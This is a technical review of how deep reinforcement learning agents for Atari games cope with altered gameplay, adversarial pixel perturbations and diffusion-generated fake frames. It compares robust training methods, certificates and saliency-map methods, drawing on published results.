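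IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of 15 variations. The other pixel agents lost more. Agents that received descriptions of objects instead of pixels resisted colour changes but not most changes to gameplay.

That pattern helps to separate the two faults. An agent that receives only the type and position of each object can't react to a change of colour, so it is largely resistant by design. In one colour-change test in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, with a red player and a blue enemy, an agent with the usual pixel input scored −2.4, while agents with various object-based inputs scored between 77 and 100. But an agent can still learn the wrong relation between relevant objects when the irrelevant pixels are removed. In Pong, the SCoBots received the positions of both the ball and the opponent, and they still followed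 the opponent's paddle.

Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) made such tests easier to run in *JAXtari* by rewriting more than 45 Atari games from scratch, so researchers can change the rules directly instead of overwriting the console's memory. For example, they can move the ladders in Kangaroo, whose positions the original game doesn't store in memory. Tests on 15 of the games covered a wider range of changes than earlier work, and PPO agents trained on the normal versions again tended to do worse when the game changed.

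The rebuilt games also give an example that looks more like fragility than a shortcut. Agents learn similarly in the old and new versions and find the same shortcuts in Kangaroo and Bank Heist, but Delfosse and colleagues say that small implementation differences prevent an agent trained on one version from transferring directly to the other. Both versions have the same objects and goal, so an agent that relied only on those should be able to play either one.

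How objects are described to an agent matters too. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that receive each object's position on the screen with agents that receive its position relative to the player. In Asterix, a cauldron five pixels to the right of the player has a different screen position on every platform, but the same relative position. Agents that receive screen positions therefore have to learn the same response many times.

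After training on 13 games, agents given the relative positions of objects lost 4% of their score on the HackAtari variations, compared with 30% for an otherwise identical network given screen positions. They also played the original games better. The difference in losses suggests that much of the second network's loss came from tying its responses to particular places on the screen. But these agents read object positions from the console's memory, not from images, so the result can't show whether they would withstand altered pixels. Relative positions also wouldn't remove the shortcut in Pong, because the SCoBots used the vertical distance between the two paddles, which is a relative position.

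## How far does training against perturbations protect an agent?

Training against perturbations can make an Atari agent almost unaffected by a change of one grey level in every input value. On some frames, researchers can prove that no such change alters the agent's action. The evidence comes mainly from Pong, Freeway, Bank Heist and Road Runner. The protection is much weaker against other kinds of change, including a large change to a single pixel.

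### An adversary who controls the screen

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, describe the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds an adversary ν to the usual states, actions and rewards, along with a set B(s) of observations that the adversary may show when the true state is s. Each step runs as follows:

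1. The game is in state s.
2. The adversary chooses an observation ν(s) from B(s).
3. The agent draws its action from π(a | ν(s)).
4. The game pays the reward and moves on from the true state s.

In the Atari experiments, B(s) contains every image that differs from the true image by at most ε in each pixel value. The worst adversary minimises the agent's total future reward.

Zhang and colleagues use a toy example with three states to prove that when an adversary can change what an agent sees, there may be no policy that is best from every state. Action 2 earns a point in the first state, and action 1 earns a point in the other two. An agent that sees the true state earns a point at every step, for a total of 100 with a discount factor of 0.99. The adversary, which can show any state in place of any other, shows the second state when the game is in the first, and the first when the game is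 in the second or third. An agent that trusts what it sees then always picks the wrong action and earns nothing, while one that ignores the screen and tosses a coin still earns 50. An agent that always takes action 1 earns 100 from the second or third state but nothing from the first.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reply in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* that such cases are rare in complex tasks. A faint change to a frame of Pong hardly ever produces a frame in which a different move is best. They therefore restrict the adversary to observations with the same best action as the true state, and prove that the best policy without an adversary is then also the best policy with one. If they are right, an agent can be robust without scoring lower. In their account, ordinary DQN agents are fragile because training reduces the average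 error of the Q-values, which can leave large errors on images very close to the ones the agent has seen.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the adversary's damage is at most

α × (the largest shift in action probabilities within B(s)), where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R_max

Here γ is the discount and R_max is the largest reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, but an agent can never lose more than 100, so the bound is informative only if the probabilities shift by less than about 0.5%. For a DQN, which gives one action all the probability, the bound helps only if the adversary can't change the action. It is still a reason to train agents to keep the same action throughout B(s).

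### Training on perturbed frames

The most direct defence is to attack the agent during training so that it learns from the altered frames. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes an early version by Behzadan and Munir, who periodically added perturbed frames to a DQN's stored experience, choosing the perturbations to maximise the error in its Q-values.

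Training against perturbations worked badly for DQN. When Zhang and colleagues attacked half of a Pong agent's frames during training, its score without an attack fell from 21 to 10.1, and it still lost every point under a repeated-gradient attack. Kos and Song had better results when they retrained an A3C agent, but they tested it only with one-step FGSM.

One likely reason for the failure is that a DQN computes its training targets from its own Q-values, so errors caused by the perturbations can spread into the targets. An image classifier trains on fixed labels, so it can learn that a perturbed photograph of a cat still shows a cat.

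*Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, Stalder and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by using two networks. A Q-network learns from clean frames in the usual way. A second network, the student, plays the game. It learns from perturbed frames, using the action that the Q-network rates highest on the clean version of each frame as the missing label. The system, RS-DQN, scored 16.7 in Pong without an attack and 15.9 with one, while an ordinary DQN fell from 20.2 to −20.7.

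### Penalising a change of action

Zhang and colleagues keep a single network and add a penalty to its training loss. If a* is the best action on the clean observation s, the penalty for their agent, SA-DQN, is

max{ max_(ŝ ∈ B(s)) [ max_(a ≠ a*) Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ], −c }

The square brackets contain the highest value of any other action minus the value of a*, both computed on an altered observation ŝ. This difference is positive if the alteration changes the action. Training reduces it until the value of a* exceeds that of every other action by at least a small margin c on every allowed observation.

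The worst ŝ is hard to find. A repeated-gradient attack can miss it, which makes the penalty too small. Another option is to calculate an upper limit on the rival's lead, but that limit may be too pessimistic. In Road Runner, the agent trained with the gradient attack scored 20,402 under attack, and the one trained with the upper limit scored 44,732.

Li and colleagues build the adversary into the main loss instead. DQN training normally reduces the mismatch between a Q-value and its target, which is the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Their agent, CAR-DQN, reduces the largest mismatch that any allowed perturbation of the frame could cause, and gives extra weight to the frames where that mismatch is greatest.

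### Working out a certificate

Interval bound propagation computes the upper limit by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a unit computes max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂), with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, and each input may move by 0.1. The weighted sum is smallest when x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.3, which gives −0.1, and largest when x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.1, which gives 0.9. The unit's output must therefore lie between 0 and 0.9. Repeating this layer by layer gives a lower and an upper bound on each action's Q-value.

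If the lowest possible Q-value of the chosen action is above the highest possible Q-value of every other action, no perturbation within the budget can change the action. The table applies this test to the earlier Pong example, using two invented sets of Q-value ranges.

| Action | Q-value on the clean frame | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.62 | 0.615 to 0.625 | 0.605 to 0.635 |
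| Stay put | 0.60 | 0.595 to 0.605 | 0.585 to 0.615 |
| Down | 0.41 | 0.405 to 0.415 | 0.395 to 0.425 |

With the narrow ranges, "up" is worth at least 0.615 and "stay put" at most 0.605, so the agent is certain to choose "up". With the wide ranges, the two overlap, so the choice can't be certified. The agent may still be safe, because the perturbation that raises "stay put" to 0.615 need not be the one that lowers "up" to 0.605. If both values depend on the same unit and rise and fall together, "up" could remain higher under every perturbation.

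Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, train agents to separate these ranges. Their method, RADIAL, adds this penalty for each rival action a:

[Q(a*) − Q(a)] × max{ 0, Q_high(a) − Q_low(a*) + ½[Q(a*) − Q(a)] }

The first factor keeps the penalty small for confusing actions with nearly equal Q-values. If every Q-value in the Pong example could move by 0.1, the penalty would be 0.0038 for "stay put" and 0.020 for "down". The penalty for "down" is about five times larger because going down would be a much worse mistake, even though the ranges of "down" and "up" don't quite touch.

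### Scores under attack

The table gives average scores with and without an attack. Every attack changes each input value by at most about 1/255, or one grey level, and follows the gradient for the stated number of steps.

| Agent | Attack steps | Pong | Freeway | Bank Heist | Road Runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 10 | 21.0 → −21.0 | 33.9 → 0 | 1,326 → 30 | 43,390 → 0 |
| DQN, half of training frames attacked | 10 | 10.1 → −21.0 | 25.4 → 0 | 1,126 → 9 | 22,944 → 14 |
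| RS-DQN (2019) | 4 | 16.7 → 15.9 | 29.3 → 27.9 | 113 → 121 | 11,920 → 9,293 |
| SA-DQN (2020) | 10 | 21.0 → 21.0 | 30.0 → 30.0 | 1,235 → 1,232 | 44,638 → 44,732 |
| RADIAL-DQN (2020) | 10 | 21.0 → 21.0 | 33.2 → 33.4 | 1,350 → 1,350 | 44,495 → 44,445 |
| CAR-DQN (2025) | 10 | 21.0 → 21.0 | 33.3 → 33.2 | 1,356 → 1,357 | 49,500 → 48,230 |

RS-DQN's low scores in Bank Heist and Road Runner mostly reflect a weaker baseline. In the same study, an ordinary DQN scored only 222 and 9,407 in those games. Later papers also understate RS-DQN's performance in Road Runner because they quote 5,753, which comes from a run in which Fischer and colleagues also attacked the agent during training.

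CAR-DQN has a higher clean score in Road Runner than the ordinary agent, but the comparison is uneven. CAR-DQN started from an ordinary agent that had already trained for 6 million steps, and then trained for another 4.5 million. This makes its higher score weaker evidence that an agent can become robust without losing points.

These experiments do not include Space Invaders or Ms Pacman. Fischer and colleagues added Boxing, and the later studies used only the four games in the table. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers chose those four because they are easy for Q-learning. Some newer work does not use Atari games at all, such as *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), which reports results on simulated robots.

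The protection can fail when perturbations are somewhat larger than those used in training. SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN were both trained against perturbations of up to 1/255. When Oikarinen and colleagues raised the attack to 5/255, SA-DQN fell to −19.8 in Pong and 3,350 in Road Runner, while RADIAL-DQN still scored 21 and 23,820.

### How much do these scores prove?

An agent can survive a gradient attack without being robust. Oikarinen and colleagues found that an A3C agent with no robust training kept its perfect score in Pong even at a perturbation size of 3/255. They suggest that its pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small area, absorb many small changes. The attack is also designed only to change the agent's action, not to make it choose a harmful one, and it sometimes raises the score.

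They therefore propose a harsher test, the greedy worst-case reward. At each step, they use the ranges to list the actions that a perturbation might cause, and make the agent take the one with the lowest value. The A3C agent scored −21 in this test. SA-DQN scored 0 in Road Runner, although it had scored 44,300 under the gradient attack in the same study. Its true worst-case score could be anywhere between the two, because the ranges may include actions that no perturbation can produce. RADIAL-DQN scored 45,770, which is much better evidence of robustness than SA-DQN's results.

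Andam and colleagues found that the settings that make a learning attacker most damaging to one agent often don't work well against another, so a test with few attackers can make an agent look safer than it is. They used 2,328 attackers per agent, compared with 30 to 200 in most earlier work.

Certificates avoid the problem of weak attacks, but each one covers a single observation. For CAR-DQN, Li and colleagues could certify 98.5% of actions in Pong, 98.1% in Freeway, 96.9% in Bank Heist and 94.7% in Road Runner. If every action in a game is certified, the adversary can't change the course of that game or its score. Zhang and colleagues achieved this in Pong. A rate of 98.1% leaves 19 actions in every thousand uncertified, and even a few may matter, since Qu and colleagues ruined a game of Breakout by altering about six frames in 535. One wrong move can also lead the agent into situations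 where no one has checked whether its actions can be certified. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the usual term "certified defense" because their method can't provide certificates for unseen data.

*CAMP in the Odyssey* certifies the expected score instead of each action, but its version of Pong lasts only one round.

### One pixel from black to white

A certificate for changes of 1/255 doesn't cover a pixel that goes from black to white, which is 255 times as large a change. Suppose the chosen action's lead over its only rival is

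D = 0.5 − x

where x is the brightness of one pixel, currently black. Changing every pixel on the screen by 1/255 reduces the lead to 0.496 at most, so the certificate is correct. Turning that one pixel white makes the lead −0.5, and the agent takes the other action.

This example is extreme because all the weight is on one pixel. In a linear model, a certificate at 1/255 means that the lead is larger than 1/255 of the sum of the weights' absolute values, so a one-pixel edit can succeed only if that pixel accounts for more than 1/255 of the sum. But training against faint whole-screen changes may encourage this kind of concentration, because it rewards the network for reducing the sum, and relying on fewer pixels is one way to do so.

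Korkmaz's 2021 study, *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, provides evidence of such concentration. Korkmaz set each pixel to black in turn and recorded how much value the agent would lose, by its own Q-values, if it took the action it preferred after the edit. The loss is zero unless the edit changes the action. Korkmaz summarised each map of these losses by dividing their sum by the square root of the sum of their squares. If k pixels had equal losses and the rest had none, the result would be √k, so its square roughly estimates the number of sensitive pixels.

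| Game | Ordinary agent | Agent trained by the SA-DQN method |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2,480 | 4 |
| Bank Heist | 1,475 | 24 |
| Freeway | 2,887 | 419 |
| Road Runner | 1,099 | 128 |

Fewer pixels can change the robustly trained agent's action, which is an improvement. But the map isn't empty, so some pixels still can, and an attacker who knew where they were would need to edit only one. The figures describe how concentrated the sensitivity is, not how strong it is, and Korkmaz didn't measure how such edits affect the score. The training studies used attacks that spread over the whole screen, so they don't show how well their agents would withstand Qu and colleagues' genetic search.

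### Broad, smooth changes

*Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* also compares the kinds of faint change that affect the two types of agent. Korkmaz used the Carlini–Wagner method to find minimal perturbations that changed the agent's action, kept only those whose values were all below 1/255, and split each into spatial frequencies. High frequencies are fine patterns that vary from pixel to pixel, and low frequencies are broad areas that become slightly lighter or darker.

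In Road Runner, Bank Heist and Freeway, the perturbations for the robustly trained agents had more of their energy at low frequencies. Korkmaz concludes that these agents may be more sensitive to broad, smooth changes. The spectra alone can't establish this, because they show which weaknesses remain but not how large a change each agent tolerates. Training might have removed the weakness to fine patterns without affecting the weakness to smooth ones.

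Korkmaz also writes that these perturbations overcome the certified defence, but they cannot change the agent's action on a frame with a valid certificate. Zhang and colleagues certified only 47.5% of SA-DQN's actions in Road Runner, so the perturbations could have worked on the other frames. In Freeway, Zhang and colleagues certified every action, so Korkmaz's agent or frames there must have differed from theirs.

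*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* provides stronger evidence by directly comparing ordinary agents with agents trained using SA-DQN or RADIAL. The study varied the picture's brightness and contrast, rotated it, and added artefacts like those of image compression. The ordinary agents withstood these changes better. Most of the changes far exceed a budget of 1/255, so the results don't contradict the certificates, but they show that robustness to one kind of change can come with greater fragility to another.

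Oikarinen and colleagues had already largely conceded this point. They warn that their method covers only changes within a numerical limit, and that words such as "robustness" may mislead people outside the field. They expect that others could extend the method to brightness, contrast and rotation by calculating ranges for those changes instead.

### Masking and denoising the picture

Another defence is to remove parts of the image before it reaches the agent. OCCAM, the masking method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, finds the moving objects in each frame and blacks out everything outside a box around each one. One version keeps the objects' appearance, and another fills each box with white. Two others also mark each object's type, one by shade and the other by giving each type a separate image.

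In Ms Pacman, agents scored between 4,549 and 7,188 when masks removed the maze from their input, compared with 3,174 for the usual input. But masking can also remove useful information. In River Raid, where the player flies along a river, masked and unmasked agents both scored about 8,000. When the river was straight, the masked agents' scores fell to between 2,705 and 2,932, while the unmasked agents scored 6,689.

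OCCAM's robustness tests changed colours and rules, as in the object-based experiments described earlier, but didn't include perturbations designed to fool the agent. In principle, a mask should erase a stray dot in the background, and white boxes should hide any change inside an object. The weak point is then the object detector, because if it mistakes a single bright pixel for a ball, the mask could turn that small change into a whole false object.

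Denoising instead tries to recover the true frame. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* tests two such defences, both based on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. DMBP reconstructs the current frame from recent ones, while DP-DQN combines a denoiser with a policy trained for the worst case. Denoising works well against ordinary perturbations. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, DP-DQN scored 30.0 under a gradient attack of size 1/255 and 29.0 under one of size 15/255.

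### Frames that show a different game

The same study then attacks these defences with images that a denoiser is unlikely to correct. Its method, SHIFT, trains a diffusion model on clean play to generate the next frame from the last four frames and actions. During generation, SHIFT steers the frame towards images that would make the agent choose an action that is harmful in the true state. A second network, trained to recognise normal frames, keeps the image realistic. The resulting frame can look normal even though an object has moved or disappeared.

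The attack has two versions. SHIFT-O continues from the true history of the game, while SHIFT-I continues from the false frames the agent has already seen, so the agent sees a consistent but imaginary game. The table shows average scores when SHIFT alters every frame. Without an attack, an ordinary DQN scores 21.0 in Pong and 34.1 in Freeway.

| Agent | Pong, SHIFT-O | Pong, SHIFT-I | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I |
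|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1.2 | 12.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 | −20.8 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 | −21.0 | 10.2 | 15.0 |
| DP-DQN (denoising) | −20.6 | −21.0 | 21.8 | 10.6 |
| DMBP (denoising) | −14.0 | −20.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 |

In Pong, every defence fails almost completely. CAR-DQN scored −20.0 even when SHIFT-O altered only a quarter of the frames, chosen for their importance. The defences help in Freeway, where SA-DQN still scored 19.4 under attack. That is more than half of the ordinary agent's clean score, so the study's claim that SHIFT cuts rewards by more than 50% doesn't hold for every defence and game.

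SHIFT has no limit on how much it may change any one pixel, yet its images can be very close to the originals overall. In Freeway, SHIFT-O's frames were slightly more similar to the true frames than those of the 1/255 gradient attack, by two standard measures of image similarity. Moving a small object changes only a few pixels, but by a large amount. Like a one-pixel edit, it can therefore exceed a per-pixel limit while leaving most of the image unchanged.

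Li and colleagues' theory excludes such attacks because a frame with the ball in a different place may call for a different move. This exclusion is reasonable for a theory of faint noise. An agent that receives a perfect forgery can't tell which game it is playing, as in the three-state example, and more training can't supply the missing information. SHIFT also requires an attacker who sees the true state at every moment and knows both the policy and its defences.

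SHIFT's images are imperfect, however, which may make the attack detectable. SHIFT-O can make an object vanish abruptly, which an agent could detect by comparing successive frames. SHIFT-I avoids such jumps, but its imaginary game drifts away from the real one, so a single true frame would reveal the attack. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* leaves open whether an attack could change a frame's content while matching both the frames the agent remembers and the true state of the game.

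## How do saliency maps use pixel changes, and do they track what the network computes?

Researchers usually make saliency maps by altering the observation, as attackers do, but for a different purpose. An attacker searches for the change that moves the action scores most, whereas most mapping methods apply one kind of change, such as a black square or a blur, to each part of the frame in turn. A map has high fidelity if the parts it highlights are the ones that matter in the network's calculation. People tend instead to judge a map by whether it highlights what a good player would watch.

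### Gradient maps

The simplest method doesn't alter any pixels. It calculates how strongly one output, such as the Q-value of the chosen action a, would respond to a tiny change in each input value:

S(i) = |∂Q(x, a) / ∂x_i|

One backward pass through the network produces the whole gradient map. FGSM uses the same kind of gradient, so the map roughly shows where a faint attack would have most of its effect. Those pixels may not belong to any object. Greydanus and colleagues argue that gradient maps are hard to interpret because following the gradient tends to produce unrealistic game images. Like gradient-based attacks, these maps also miss pixels that matter only when they change a lot.

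Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compared several types of gradient-based saliency map on agents for Breakout and Seaquest. Plain gradients mixed the important features with a lot of noise. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, gave the clearest and steadiest maps. Grad-CAM weights each filter's activity by its average gradient. It worked better on poorly trained agents, but its maps were often inverted, and in Seaquest they missed the oxygen bar and the rescued divers. The maps were judged by eye, so the comparison shows which are easiest to read but doesn't establish which are correct.

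### Covering or blurring a region

Occlusion slides a small square across the frame, fills it with one colour and measures the effect on the chosen action's score q:

S = q(I) − q(I′)

Here I is the original frame and I′ the altered one. The method needs only the network's inputs and outputs, so it works on any agent. But someone has to choose the fill colour, and the square can add information as well as remove it. Greydanus and colleagues give the example of a grey square that raises an image classifier's confidence that the image shows an elephant.

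They chose to blur the frame locally instead:

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, made with a Gaussian blur whose standard deviation is three pixels. M is a soft round mask centred on the point (i, j), with a standard deviation of five pixels, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The result is blurred near (i, j) and sharp elsewhere. If z_a and z′_a are the logits for action a before and after the blur, the score for that point is

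S(i, j) = ½ Σ_a (z_a − z′_a)²

Greydanus and colleagues calculated this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which required 256 altered frames for their 80 × 80 input, and enlarged the result to the size of the screen. They drew a second map for the critic, using half the squared change in its value estimate. They used logits instead of probabilities because logits made the maps look sharper.

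The blur is described as making the agent less certain where an object is, but it also makes very small objects almost disappear. If a ball fills one pixel on a black background, a blur of this width leaves about 2% of its brightness at the centre. A large object mainly loses its sharp edges. In an evenly coloured area, the blurred copy is identical to the original, so the score is zero, even if adding a bright dot there would change the action.

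### Random masks and superpixels

RISE and LIME, first developed for image classifiers, hide many parts of the frame at once. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) describes how both work on game frames.

RISE creates N coarse random grids in which each cell is visible with probability p, and enlarges them into smooth masks M_1 to M_N. The score of pixel λ is

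S(λ) = (1 / pN) Σ_k q(I ⊙ M_k) M_k(λ)

This is roughly the average score over the masks that leave λ visible. Suppose q is 1 whenever the ball is visible and 0 otherwise, and p is 0.5. The ball's pixels then score 1. A background pixel far from the ball scores 0.5, because the ball is visible in half of the masks that show that pixel. RISE ranks the pixels correctly in this case, but it gives a high score to pixels that have no effect on q.

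LIME divides the frame into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It blacks out random combinations of patches, records the agent's output each time, and fits a simple model, usually a linear regression, that predicts the output from which patches are present. Samples closer to the original frame count more in the fit. LIME uses each patch's weight in the fitted model as its importance. A linear model can't represent an effect that two objects have only in combination, such as when the distance between the ball and the paddle determines the move, so LIME divides that effect between them.

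### Scoring one action

The blur score adds up changes across all actions. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) object in *Explain Your Move* that this highlights features irrelevant to the action being explained. In one of their chess positions, removing White's queen lowers the value of every move, so the blur-style score marks the queen as important even though it plays no part in the tactic behind the chosen move.

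Their method, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), can use any kind of alteration and changes only the scoring. It first turns the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function and measures how much the chosen action â loses:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

It then leaves â out, applies the softmax to the remaining actions alone, and compares the two resulting distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

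D = KL(P_rem(s′) ‖ P_rem(s)),  K = 1 / (1 + D)

K is 1 if the other actions keep the same values relative to each other, and it approaches 0 as they shift. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose three actions have Q-values of 2.0, 1.5 and 0. A pixel change that lowers the first to 1.0 gives Δp = 0.24 and K = 1, so S = 0.39. A pixel change that raises the third to 2.5 gives a slightly larger Δp of 0.27, but it also changes the relative Q-values of the other two actions, so K falls to 0.58 and S to 0.37.

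The appendix to an earlier version of the benchmark, Huber, Limmer and André (2021), *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, gives the same formula except that K is the divergence itself. The first alteration would then score 0 and the second 0.39, the reverse of what Puri and colleagues intended. The 2022 version defines K as 1 / (1 + KL), though with the two distributions in the opposite order.

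For Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, Puri and colleagues show only example maps. They took their measurements in chess, where 40 players tried to solve 15 puzzles. The players solved 72% with SARFA's maps, 57% with no map and 41% with maps that used the blur method's score. SARFA's maps therefore helped people find good moves, which is a sensible test when the program being explained plays chess very well. It is a poor test of whether a map reflects what an Atari agent computes, because if the agent relies on the wrong object, a faithful map should highlight that object and mislead anyone looking for the right move.

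### A high score is not power over the action

The table compares the blur score with SARFA's score for five invented changes to an agent's outputs.

| Outputs before | Outputs after | Blur score | SARFA score | Does the top action change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.5, 0 | 3.0, 2.5, 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 | No |
| 1.00, 0.90 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.0036 | 0.06 | Yes |
| 3.0, 0 | 2.0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.13 | No |
| 2.0, 1.5, 0 | 1.0, 1.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0.39 | Yes |
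| 2.0, 1.5, 0 | 2.0, 1.5, 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.37 | Yes |

In the first row, every output rises by 1, so the blur score is ½(1² + 1² + 1²) = 1.5. If the outputs are logits, the softmax cancels the shift and no probability changes. In the second row, each output moves by 0.06, so the blur score is ½(0.06² + 0.06²) = 0.0036. The agent's preferred action changes in the second row, even though the blur score is more than 400 times as high in the first.

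SARFA correctly gives the first row a score of zero, but it ranks the third row above the second, and only the second changes the action. This happens because SARFA measures how much probability the chosen action loses, and an action with a large lead can lose a lot of probability and remain the most likely.

Saliency therefore does not measure whether a change to the input alters the agent's action. A score that did would have to account for the action gap. Korkmaz's maps of sensitive pixels accounted for it by recording a loss only when the preferred action changed. By that measure, the second row would score 0.10, the difference between the two original values, and the first and third rows would score zero.

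A saliency map made by blurring may not predict which few-pixel attacks will work. When the agent's top two actions have nearly equal scores, changing one pixel in a low-saliency region may change its choice. An attacker can also put a white dot on an empty background, where the blur method always gives zero saliency. Conversely, blurring a high-saliency region may shift all the action scores together without changing the agent's choice.

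### Randomising the network's layers

A map that explains what a network has learned should change if someone destroys what it has learned. Adebayo and colleagues used this idea to test saliency maps for image classifiers. The experimenter replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers, redraws the map, and repeats this layer by layer down to the input, leaving the earlier replacements in place. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing much about the learned weights. Some gradient-based methods failed the test. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image, much as an edge detector does.

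Rosynski and colleagues dispute that conclusion for game-playing agents. A Seaquest agent they were developing scored more than 3,000 points and seemed to be learning well, but guided backpropagation showed strong, chaotic gradients in the part of the network that estimates the value of the state. They traced these to programming errors that had wrongly connected one layer and incorrectly merged two parts of the network. An edge detector wouldn't have helped them find the errors, so the maps must have reflected something about the network. The maps could still fail the randomisation test, because a map can contain some information about the weights along with much of the original image.

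Huber and colleagues applied the test to perturbation-based maps. They trained DQN agents on Ms Pacman, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and took 1,000 states from each game. The agents played Breakout and Space Invaders very well, but Ms Pacman and Frostbite badly. For each state, they compared the maps before and after randomisation using three similarity measures, calibrated so that unrelated random maps scored close to zero.

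Most methods depended on the learned weights about as much as the best gradient methods had in earlier tests on classifiers. The blur method was an exception, because randomizing the output layer changed its maps very little. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference. Scoring only the chosen action, as occlusion does, made the maps depend far more on the output layer.

Huber and colleagues suggest that the original score measures a general change across all the outputs, and the algebra supports this. If h and h′ are the activities of the last hidden layer before and after the blur, and W contains the output weights, the blur score is ½‖W(h − h′)‖². For a random W, its expected value is proportional to ‖h − h′‖². The saliency map of a network with random output weights will therefore still tend to highlight the regions where blurring changes the hidden layer most. The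 change in a single action's score also depends on the direction of h − h′ relative to that action's weights, and randomising the weights destroys this relationship.

LIME also did badly on one of the three measures, which compares the edges in two maps. This was probably because LIME uses the same superpixels for a given frame whatever the network's weights, so the edges stay in the same places.

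Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights, and the map could still highlight the wrong pixels.

### Revealing pixels in order of importance

To test whether the highlighted pixels are the ones that matter, Huber and colleagues used an insertion test:

1. Replace the whole observation with black or with random noise.
2. Reveal the 84 positions that the map ranks highest, which is about 1.2% of the frame.
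3. Record the network's output for the action that the map explains.
4. Reveal the next 84 and repeat until the whole frame is visible.

If the map ranks the pixels well, the output should rise early, which makes the area under the curve large.

The test needs two versions for a DQN because each Q-value combines how good the situation is with how good the action is. One version used the chosen action's Q-value divided by its Q-value on the original frame. The other used the action's advantage, which is its Q-value minus the average over all actions. For the Q-values of 0.62, 0.60 and 0.41 in the earlier Pong example, the advantage of moving up is 0.62 − 0.54 = 0.08. Adding 0.3 to every Q-value changes the first measure but not the second.

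The methods also have settings, such as the size of the square or the number of masks, which researchers often adjust until the maps look reasonable. This favours convincing maps over faithful ones. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings and used insertion scores to choose among those that took no more than about three seconds per map. The best setting for occlusion was a black square one pixel wide, but it took 11 seconds per map, so they used a wider one.

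The table gives the average areas for Ms Pacman. The last row is for maps made of random numbers.

| Method | Q-value, from black | Advantage, from black | Q-value, from noise | Advantage, from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion with grey | 0.32 | −0.13 | 2.98 | 0.44 |
| SARFA with black | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blur | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
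| Blur method | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| LIME (SLIC superpixels) | 2.47 | 0.67 | 0.62 | −0.36 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

No method did well on every measure. Occlusion was best at finding the pixels that affect the Q-value, and SARFA at finding those that affect the advantage. Breakout was an exception, where LIME did best on most measures, although the results also varied most from state to state. In Ms Pacman, the other methods often highlighted the score display, but none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at did. A high score is a sign of how the game is going, but a player doesn't need it to choose a direction. A map that highlights the score display may therefore explain the agent's value estimate faithfully but explain its move poorly.

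In Space Invaders, random maps effectively tied with the best methods when the test started from noise and measured the advantage, scoring 0.89 to their 0.87. The random maps' scores had a standard deviation of 4.2 across the 1,000 states, so their average has a standard error of about 0.13. After Huber and colleagues changed the fill, grey occlusion scored 1.04 and SARFA with blur scored 1.02, still only about one standard error above the random maps.

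Frostbite gives clearer evidence that the fill matters. On the same measure, the best method at first scored 0.38, slightly below random maps at 0.40, but SARFA with blur then reached 0.73. The states vary much less in that game, so a gain that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Why the fill matters

In the Ms Pacman table, switching occlusion from black to grey almost reverses its results. A linear model shows how the fill can matter so much. If the chosen action's score is Σ w_i x_i, covering a patch with brightness c lowers the score by

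Σ w_i (x_i − c)

with the sum running over the patch. Where the background is black, x_i = 0. A black patch then changes nothing, but a grey one with c = 0.5 shifts the score by half the sum of the weights. For a patch of 5 × 5 pixels in one frame, each with a weight of 0.01, the shift is 0.125, or about six times the action gap of 0.02 in the Pong example. The grey patch has covered nothing, so the map would be showing how the network reacts to a grey square in an empty part of the screen.

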